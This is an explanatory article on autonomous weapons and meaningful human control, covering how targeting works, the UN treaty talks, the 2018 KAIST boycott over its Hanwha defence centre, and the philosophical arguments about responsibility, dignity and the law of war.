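# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons, and the Limits Universities and Companies Set on Military AI

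## What is an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select and attack targets after a person activates it, without anyone choosing each target. Some, such as the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, are decades old and draw few objections. Others can search an area for hours before they strike, and a few could fire on people. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Much of the dispute concerns what a person must still do when such a weapon attacks. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known term for this role, and governments, universities and companies have all tried to set limits using that phrase or a similar one.

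No single definition is universally accepted, as the US Congressional Research Service (2025) notes, but the official ones have much in common. Sari (2026) compares several of them in a legal working paper on target selection, and the same two verbs recur. The weapon *selects* a target, meaning it picks out a particular one, and *engages* it, meaning it applies force.

### One attack, step by step

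An army that wants to destroy an enemy radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles attacks in six steps: it finds the radar, identifies it, selects it as a target, decides whether to strike, strikes, and assesses the result.

Finding means noticing that something is there, and machines already do much of this work. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, can zoom in on types of object that its operators chose beforehand and send back pictures, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). To identify an object, software compares the sensor reading with a stored pattern, called the target profile. The profiles SIPRI found were crude. They used shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. Radars are easy to identify because they emit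 a distinctive signal. Recognition worked reliably in good weather against an empty background, but false detections rose in bad weather or cluttered scenes. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, so machines can now do at least as much as the survey describes.

If the search finds more than one radar, either the army or its weapon has to select one. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars, follows priority rules that its users load before launch. If it finds no first-choice target, it moves on to second-choice targets.

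Deciding whether to strike is harder. The decision can depend on whether the radar's crew is surrendering, whether a family has parked beside it, and whether destroying the radar is worth the harm the explosion will do. No weapon in SIPRI's survey could make these judgements, although one sentry gun could recognise raised hands. An autonomous weapon skips this step and strikes when the sensor reading fits the target profile. The human judgement is made earlier, at activation, when a commander chooses a kind of target, an area and a length of time without knowing which object the weapon will find there. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for a treaty conference in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

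Machines have carried out much of the strike itself since the Second World War, when munitions that home in on a target were introduced. A person usually assesses the damage through a separate sensor, because the munition is destroyed when it explodes.

### Four weapons side by side

The crew of a remotely piloted drone can choose every target and make every decision to fire, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in a November 2026 explainer. The drone may fly itself between waypoints, but that does not affect whom it attacks.

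The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range. Its control system checks whether each object the radar detects is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. If the results fall within limits that the crew can adjust by hand, the gun can fire. SIPRI assumed that such guns normally operate without waiting for approval, because they are the last line of defence, but found little public information about the rules that navies apply.

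The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target with a warhead. It flies to an assigned area, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and attacks their source. The later Harpy NG can search for nine hours. In 2017 SIPRI counted only four models of loitering munition in service that could find, track and attack a target on their own, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started similar projects and dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

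The pilot of a drone with automatic terminal guidance flies it by video, picks out a vehicle and locks on, and software then steers the last stretch to impact. Missiles have long had comparable guidance. SIPRI uses the term for projectiles whose seeker switches on shortly before impact. It thought it debatable whether guided munitions count as autonomous weapons, since operators usually assign their targets in advance. That assessment changes if the software may search for its own target. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, for example, can search for armoured vehicles in an area its operator assigns.

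| Weapon | Who or what picks the particular target | What sets off the strike | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew, on video | The crew's command | Everything until the weapon leaves the drone |
| Phalanx gun | Software, by course and speed | A reading within set limits | The limits beforehand; the crew can also stop the gun |
| Harpy | Software, by radar signals | A matching signal in the assigned area | Area and type of target, before launch |
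| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, on video | The pilot's lock-on | The choice of target until lock-on; later only if the design and the radio link allow it |

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses three labels that the campaign group Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. A weapon with a human *in* the loop can select targets and use force only on a person's command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop can do both alone, while a person watches and can override it. A weapon with a human *out* of the loop can do both without any human input or interaction. The remotely piloted drone falls under the first label, the Phalanx usually under the second and the Harpy under the third.

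The label alone does not show how much time the person has to act. Britain's Rapier air defence missile took six seconds from detecting an aircraft to launch. Armoured vehicles carry systems that shoot down anti-tank rockets, and at least one of these reacts in under a millisecond. Its crew can shut it off, so one could describe them as "on the loop", but they have no chance to judge any particular shot. In practice, an override often comes too late to protect the first victim. Velez-Green (2015) defends such weapons in *The South Korean Sentry*, but concedes that an operator who stopped a gun firing at the wrong people would probably be too late to save the first of them.

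The label also doesn't indicate what the person understands. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending warplane and gave the order to fire. SIPRI blames poor training and hard-to-read displays for failures of this kind.

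Before launching a Brimstone missile at an area, the operator has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians are inside it. A commander who launches one at a tank column in empty desert may know more about the outcome than an officer who approves a target that appears as a dot on a screen, even though only the officer is "in the loop".

The same weapon can fit several labels, depending on how it is used. In one mode of the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. In another, the weapon works alone. Azerbaijan's forces used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, where it struck six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. It was reportedly in the supervised mode, but a witness on the ground would have had little way to confirm that.

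### South Korea's sentry gun

Outsiders often have to rely on other people's claims about how autonomous a weapon is. SIPRI's data included 154 systems with automatic targeting functions, and for 31 of them open sources did not show whether the system could attack by itself. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, shows how this uncertainty arises.

According to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*, Samsung Techwin, then part of the electronics group, developed the gun with Korea University. It was designed to watch the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. Cameras and heat and motion detectors could spot a person up to two miles away by day, and the gun could issue a spoken warning and recognise a gesture of surrender. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, reported that it distinguished humans from animals and could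 fire its machine gun "if necessary". Accounts differ on who decided whether firing was necessary.

Velez-Green collected the evidence on whether the gun could fire autonomously. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research said that it could, as did several large news outlets. The head of Samsung's development team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could, though this inference rests on a single word. Samsung maintained that a person had to engage a key before the gun could fire, and in 2010 a spokesman denied that it could fire automatically. These denials are also weak evidence, because neither the company nor the government could easily have admitted to an autonomous gun after the bad press the project had already drawn. Velez-Green concludes that "we cannot be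 sure". Two years later SIPRI, relying on press reports, accepted Samsung's version, in which the gun only alerted an operator, who then took over.

Sources disagree even about where the gun was used. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the army was placing the robots at a guard post on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone. SIPRI wrote that the army never fielded them there, reasoning that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the army obeyed the armistice. According to SIPRI, the army instead tested the robots in Afghanistan and Iraq before the gun was retired.

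A second Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, suggests why inspecting the hardware would not have helped. Its maker, DODAAM, first built it to run the whole sequence alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added more restrictive modes. In the most restrictive one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM says that all its customers use that mode. The product still has the fully autonomous mode, and the gun looks the same whichever mode it is in.

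### Decision aids and artificial intelligence

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then order the attack. It may be only software in a headquarters, and the weapon that carries out the order may be an ordinary shell. When sensor data match the target profile, a decision-support system recommends a strike, while an autonomous weapon carries one out, though the computation can be identical. For example, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence calculates where an incoming rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value. That calculation is advice when an operator must approve each launch, but in a mode where interceptors can launch without approval, the system uses it to select targets.

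Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. The Phalanx relies on three simple checks, and engineers built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Conversely, a program that uses machine learning to search surveillance footage may have no connection to a weapon. Machine learning matters here chiefly because it makes behaviour harder to predict. A system that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures may react unpredictably to a scene unlike any of them, and its developers often cannot explain why. The ICRC holds that adding AI increases unpredictability "exponentially". It uses that word as an advocate and has not measured the increase, but the mechanism behind its concern is real.

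### The rules of war and the treaty talks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all these weapons. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects: a gunner may fire on an army truck but must spare the school bus behind it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage: a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one lookout on its roof.
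- Precautions in attack oblige the attacker to take every feasible step to spare civilians: if a crew can wait until a market has emptied without losing its target, it must wait.

Whether a sentry gun can lawfully fire without human approval may depend on where it is used. The models that SIPRI examined detected people by heat and movement and could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Some lawyers conclude that firing without human approval would always be unlawful. Others think it lawful in a place where no civilian could reasonably be present and the force would be proportionate, usually citing the Korean demilitarized zone (DMZ). Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat every human there as an enemy, and defends the choice on the grounds that civilians stay out and most North Korean refugees leave through China. But the safety of a defector who did walk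 south would depend on the gun recognising raised hands.

Governments discuss whether these rules are enough at meetings held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists ten days of sessions for 2026. The group's task, which its chair read out according to a United Nations transcript, is to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument will be binding. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the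 group's working description of LAWS depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Super aEgis II would therefore seem to qualify even if every owner keeps it locked behind a password.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. At the CCW conference a month later, the United States and Russia were reportedly among those opposed to an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the parties settled for two more years of expert talks, A News reported. Parties can also agree to a text while interpreting it differently. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 parties accepted the experts'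 draft in September, but Türkiye had first put on record its understanding that the draft creates no new legal obligations.

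## What happened at KAIST in 2018?

In April 2018 KAIST, a state-run science university in the South Korean city of Daejeon, promised not to do research on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. More than 50 researchers abroad had just announced a boycott of the university because it had opened a laboratory with an arms company. They called off the boycott five days later, and KAIST kept its contract with the company.

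### The opening and the newspaper report

KAIST and Hanwha Systems, the defence electronics arm of the Hanwha conglomerate, opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. KAIST later took its announcement off its website, but others had already quoted it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, copied out the centre's goal, which was to "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". The four projects appear in New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons*:

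- command and decision systems
- navigation algorithms for very large unmanned undersea vehicles
- aircraft training systems
- tracking and recognition of objects

The Korea Times gave a more alarming description. In *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun (2018) wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". These were the reporter's own words, not a quotation. Jun defined AI arms as weapons that would search for and destroy targets without human control, and gave missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters as examples of this class of weapon. A Hanwha official told Jun that the centre would work on the same four projects KAIST had named, and that the aim was to finish them by the end of the year. KAIST was to contribute 25 researchers.

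Later reports confused the examples with the projects. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, reported in Fortune that the centre would write software for missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. But the reporter may not have invented the link to autonomous arms. In April, Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, wrote in the same newspaper that the partners had themselves announced their entry into that competition in a press release. Park did not quote the release, and the surviving quotations from KAIST's announcement do not contain the phrase. Park did quote Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, on combining AI with existing "weapons systems".

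### Letters without an answer

On 5 March Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister and sent a copy to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. She asked whether the centre's systems would become weapons. She also reminded the minister that South Korea had said at the 2015 UN talks that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". KAIST was also familiar with the debate, since one of its representatives had given a presentation at the 2016 talks.

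Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had organised earlier open letters against autonomous weapons, wrote to Shin separately. In Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled that, as far as he knew, neither Walsh nor the campaign received a reply, and that Walsh proposed a boycott after two weeks. Russell also wrote privately to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST. Kang apparently knew nothing about the contract, which KAIST had signed after he left office. It is unclear why Shin did not reply in March.

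### What the letter threatened

Walsh released the boycott letter on 4 April, five days before government experts were due to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The signatories worked in 30 countries, though none of them in South Korea, and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, declared a boycott of all collaboration with any part of the university. They gave three examples of what they would refuse to do:

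- visit KAIST
- host visitors from KAIST
- contribute to any research project involving KAIST

The signatories would end the boycott once KAIST's president, Shin, gave assurances that the centre "will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They also urged KAIST to work on uses of AI that improve human lives, but did not make this a condition. They did not ask KAIST to close the centre, publish its contract or admit inspectors.

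Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, as Crowder (2018) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Russell told Hsu that he usually had misgivings about boycotts, but considered this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against such weapons. Threatening to boycott the whole university also put more pressure on KAIST. Most of the signatories had no reason to visit the defence laboratory, so a promise to avoid it alone would have had little effect.

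### Why Hanwha's other products mattered

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to go off can kill civilians long afterwards. More than 100 countries had signed the treaty banning them, but South Korea had not. In the background notes to their letter, Walsh and colleagues pointed out that the Hanwha group helped to produce these weapons and that Norway had excluded the group from its $380 billion pension fund on ethical grounds. Walsh counted the partnership among the "serious warning signs" about the centre, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018).

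Hanwha's record suggested that foreign disapproval, or even a treaty that South Korea had not joined, might not stop the group from making a weapon. The signatories therefore had reason to want KAIST itself to set a limit, even though the record did not show what the centre would build.

Some of the claims about Hanwha were imprecise. The Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2018) described Hanwha Systems as one of two South Korean makers of cluster munitions. A company spokesman denied this to Park and said that Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company, made them. If so, the letter was accurate, because it named the group. The organisers also criticised Hanwha Systems over the SGR-A1 sentry gun. Their closing press release, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), called the gun "a fully autonomous weapon". Samsung had developed the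 gun, and Velez-Green could not establish whether it was able to fire without a person.

### Shin's reply and the end of the boycott

KAIST responded within hours, perhaps partly because a journalist had contacted it. The university issued its denial after hearing from Times Higher Education, according to the magazine's article *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Shin then repeated the denial to the Korean press on 5 April.

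The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott over alleged contribution* gives the fullest account of his statement. Shin said he was "saddened" by the boycott and denied any intention to develop "lethal autonomous weapons system and killer robots". He said the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, while KAIST would educate researchers and give advice. He also said the research did not "target individual attacks", a phrase he did not explain. Other reports of the statement, including the one in the Taipei Times, contained the commitment that mattered most to the signatories. Shin said KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

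By KAIST's account, it gave up nothing, because it had never planned such weapons. Park reported that on the day of Shin's public statement, the university also said it would continue its defence research and its cooperation with Hanwha. None of the four listed projects was a weapon, which supports the denial. KAIST did invite suspicion by removing its announcement without giving a reason and, after the boycott began, by describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm", although the company's website advertised guided weapons. This looks like an attempt to limit embarrassment, and it is poor evidence that anyone at KAIST was building an autonomous weapon.

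Walsh welcomed "two significant concessions" but had doubts. He had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. That matches the number of projects announced, so his informant may have been describing the same list in harsher terms. Even so, Walsh wanted to know how anyone could keep meaningful control over a submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. KAIST has not answered publicly.

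After consulting the other signatories, he ended the boycott on Monday 9 April, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. KAIST confirmed this the same day, according to Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*. The date of 10 April probably comes from articles that appeared a day later, such as TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018), which also says the boycott ended on 9 April.

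### Which projects could serve a weapon?

All four projects had possible military uses, but they differ in how close they come to choosing a target.

| Announced project | In Shin's own description? | Possible use in an attack | Possible use without a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and decision systems | Not by name; he mentioned "efficient logistical systems" | Ranking targets for a commander | Planning deliveries of fuel and food |
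| Navigation for large undersea vehicles | Yes, as unmanned navigation | Bringing an armed vehicle within range | Surveying the seabed |
| Aircraft training systems | Yes | Preparing crews for combat | Teaching crews to handle emergencies |
| Object tracking and recognition | No | Finding and following a target | Spotting a person lost at sea |

Object recognition comes closest to an autonomous weapon. A program that can recognise and follow a truck becomes part of one when engineers connect it to a warhead and let a match trigger a strike. The same program helps find survivors if they connect it to a camera on a rescue helicopter.

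Shin's promise might not cover a command system that recommended targets, because that would be a decision-support system and he spoke only of autonomous weapons. Aircraft training is the furthest from target selection, although better-trained crews may fight better.

Navigation software chooses a vehicle's route but not its targets, so the difficulty Walsh saw arises once the vehicle carries weapons. If an armed submarine loses contact, its operators cannot approve an attack, and it must either hold its fire or attack on instructions it received before it dived. Undersea navigation also has peaceful uses. Woo reports in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'* that Hanwha Systems and KAIST joined a consortium in 2021 to develop a swarm of unmanned submarines for maritime search and rescue.

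Shin's description left out object recognition. It also left out the command system, unless "logistical systems" was another name for it. The Reuters report in the Taipei Times attributed the full list of four to the university in the same week, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was hiding them.

### What the promise left out

Shin's denials were about what KAIST and the centre intended. His sentence about human dignity went further by committing the whole university to a rule for its future research, but that rule still left three large gaps.

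Shin did not define meaningful human control. Suppose a naval officer chooses a stretch of sea and a type of warship, and an armed submarine then hunts there for a week without contact. One engineer could argue that the officer's choices were meaningful control, and another that nobody controlled the attack because nobody knew which ship it would hit or when. Shin's wording does not settle which is right, and governments had not agreed on a definition he could have used.

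He also promised no inspections or reports that would let others check his statement, and named nobody at KAIST who would rule on a doubtful project. Russell told Hsu that, short of KAIST repudiating the contract, the statement "was the best we could hope for". He added that many signatories thought they would have to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. The signatories had no right of access that would have let them do this.

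The promise also covered only KAIST's own actions, not what Hanwha could do with the results. If KAIST's researchers improved a tracking algorithm and Hanwha's engineers later built it into a munition that picks its own targets, KAIST could say it had kept its word. This is a practical concern because, by Shin's account, KAIST only taught and advised, which left others to build the product. The contract may have restricted Hanwha's use of the results, but no public copy is known.

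Some people thought the promise was broader than it was. In a closing statement to New Atlas, Walsh said that KAIST had agreed to ensure meaningful human control of "any AI-based weapon that will be developed". That could include weapons Hanwha built alone, which Shin had not mentioned. Sohn reported an assurance that KAIST would not develop AI-based weapons at all, but Shin's wording does not rule out AI weapons that a person controls. The boycott letter contributed to these differences because it also left "meaningful human control" undefined and called only for an assurance.

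### Ethics at KAIST after the boycott

Within about two months, KAIST had set up a subcommittee on AI ethics under its institute for artificial intelligence. *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) describes its purpose as studying ethical questions and does not mention any power to review or stop a defence contract. On 21 June the institute held a public forum on AI ethics and policy. Walsh was among the speakers (UnBias, *kaist workshop on taiming ai engineering ethics and policy*, 2018). He returned to the campus in April 2019 for a panel on responsibility for AI at a Times Higher Education summit.

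KAIST also has some kind of ethics code. The website of its AI institute displays undated "Codes of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". A news report on the government's own guidelines, Daum's *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, mentioned that KAIST had developed a standard. No known public decision by the university applies its code, or the subcommittee's advice, to military research.

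### Defence work up to 2026

No technical report, list of publications or notice of closure for the 2018 centre has surfaced, so outsiders cannot tell whether it completed its four projects or whether Hanwha used the results. Hanwha Systems began work in 2023 on a prototype of an extra-large unmanned undersea vehicle for the navy, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of Future Navy's Core Extra-Large Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*. The centre's navigation project was meant for a similar kind of vehicle, but this similarity does not show that the project contributed to the prototype. Unpublished or classified records may contain more information.

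KAIST's defence research as a whole is much easier to trace, and it grew. In 2019 KAIST gained a seven-year Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which KAIST described in its announcement as a foundation for core defence technologies. The same announcement included a six-year laboratory for groups of unmanned vehicles, with a budget of 3.6 billion won. A centre for theatre defence followed in 2020, and KAIST's *Research Center* page lists its subject as guidance and control.

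KAIST's partnership with Hanwha also continued. In June 2020 Hanwha Systems announced a 19 billion won naval programme to control groups of unmanned surface vessels. A government defence agency led the work, KAIST took part, and Kim (2020) expected it to run through 2024. Two months later Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI signed a three-year research agreement (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the group, opened an "Autonomy Hub" on the campus to help military vehicles navigate rough ground without prior information (Asia Economy, *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*).

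The army also opened a research centre at KAIST in 2023, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023). That year KAIST began developing very small military drones and drones that can land on difficult terrain, in a project with a total budget of 12.95 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*. In July 2025 KAIST agreed to set up a Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center with the arms maker LIG Nex1, according to Asia Economy's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*.

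A centre for AI in electronic warfare most closely resembles the 2018 command project. The defence AI company Funzin announced the centre in 2025 with Hanwha Systems, Korea Aerospace Industries and KAIST, as reported in Seoul AI Association's *Funzin advances research on electromagnetic-spectrum physical AI technology through strengthened industry–academia cooperation* (2025). The partners want software that detects, analyses and prioritises threats. Funzin also plans a decision-support system and components for Korean electronic weapons, according to Venture Square's *펀진, ‘AI-전자기전 특화연구센터’ 개소*.

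None of this shows that KAIST broke its promise. The unmanned vessels and vehicles might be unarmed, and the software that ranks threats might leave every decision to attack to an officer. But several of these projects could supply parts for an autonomous weapon, and KAIST has published no known account of how it checks them against what Shin said in 2018.

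## Why should a human decide whom to attack?

The researchers who boycotted KAIST assumed that a person should control an attack. Different arguments for that view lead to different limits. Someone who worries about mistakes could accept an autonomous weapon that made fewer of them than soldiers do, but someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to kill a person would object however accurate the weapon became.

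### Who answers for the killing?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the system calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow, a philosopher, asked whom a court should try instead. His argument has two premises:

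1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, nobody can fairly answer for it.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

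Most of the article defends the second premise by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will do things they could not predict. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commander who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for them. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does, so punishing the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. If it could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little reason to send it in a soldier's place. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this,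 where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine's behaviour came between the order and the outcome.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to take the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group that operated in and around Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who hands a dangerous tool to someone who cannot be trusted with it is negligent and answers for the result. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who deploy an unreliable robot are responsible for its killings, and engineers or regulators may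 share the blame.

Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a robot could meet a morally adequate standard of reliability and still kill a few civilians through no one's fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That would reduce the unfairness Sparrow describes, because the person volunteered, but it would not help a grieving family understand why their relative was chosen.

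For weapons that exist today, the reply is stronger than the argument. Sparrow himself treated them as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The users of a Harpy NG load its priorities before launch, so they can answer for launching it. It may still be difficult to prove who was negligent when a designer, a tester and a commander each contributed to the mistake, but better records and clear legal duties could reduce this problem of evidence.

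### Does a machine have to understand what it takes?

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he warned that an adequate system of legal accountability might be impossible, and argued that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quoted him as saying, "Machines lack morality and mortality." UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported his view that taking any life required at least some deliberation. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had written of "the dehumanization of lethal decision-making".

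The argument from dignity has two premises. The first is that a decision to kill someone respects that person's worth only if whoever makes it can understand what a life is worth. The second is that machines cannot understand this, according to Human Rights Watch because they are not living beings. If both are true, letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, even if the person is a lawful target and a soldier would also have fired.

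But artillery shells and mines do not understand death either, and a gunner may never see the people a shell kills. Sparrow later argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. A 2016 response, also titled *Robots and Respect*, calls this distinction "illusory" and concludes that it cannot make autonomous weapons morally different from existing methods of war.

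Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner at least decides to shell a particular place at a particular time, while a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose who will die. The difference is real but one of degree, since a gunner who shells a wood does not choose who will die there either. Comparing autonomous weapons with mines helps critics of the argument less, because Sparrow had already objected to anti-personnel mines in 2007 on the ground that nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. He could therefore condemn both weapons for the same reason. But someone who accepts shelling an unseen enemy needs to explain why letting software make the final choice adds a separate wrong. The dignity argument also has little force against a weapon that attacks only unoccupied equipment, such as incoming missiles.

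### Can software judge what the law requires?

International humanitarian law demands judgements that depend on the situation. The legal argument for human control can be put like this:

1. Before an attack, someone must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
2. Software cannot make these judgements reliably in the conditions of war.
3. A weapon that attacks people without human judgement will therefore sometimes break the law.

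A camera can recognise hands raised in surrender, but the law also protects a wounded soldier who may be unable to raise them. Heyns said that humans could use their understanding of "the bigger picture" to see when leniency was called for, according to Common Dreams (2013). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. It says those at risk include civilians and wounded, sick and surrendering fighters.

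The ICRC sees much less risk in attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects can change from military to civilian within hours. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to ordinary passengers by the afternoon. A weapon launched while the bus was carrying soldiers could destroy it after it had become a civilian object again.

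Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it means weighing the military value of an attack against the harm to civilians. The value of destroying a tank depends on whether it is about to join a battle or has broken down, and the harm depends on who is nearby. The Australian Human Rights Commission doubts that an autonomous weapon could weigh the two. It cites the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called it "morally repugnant" for machines to judge proportionality in matters of life and death.

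Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who criticised the KAIST boycott, offers the strongest reply, which is that soldiers also misjudge these things, often out of fear. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. The USS *Vincennes* incident supports part of his argument, because the ship's officers misread computer data that was correct. But the computer was only reporting what the airliner was doing. If it had controlled the missiles, it would also have had to judge whether to attack.

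Simpson and Müller describe Arkin as holding that using robots is justified if fewer lives would be lost than if humans did the fighting. They think this is too simple, because a policy can save lives overall while unfairly endangering some people. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | What happens to the risk | Expected deaths |
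|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | It stays at 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | It falls to 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice some people's safety | It falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | It disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

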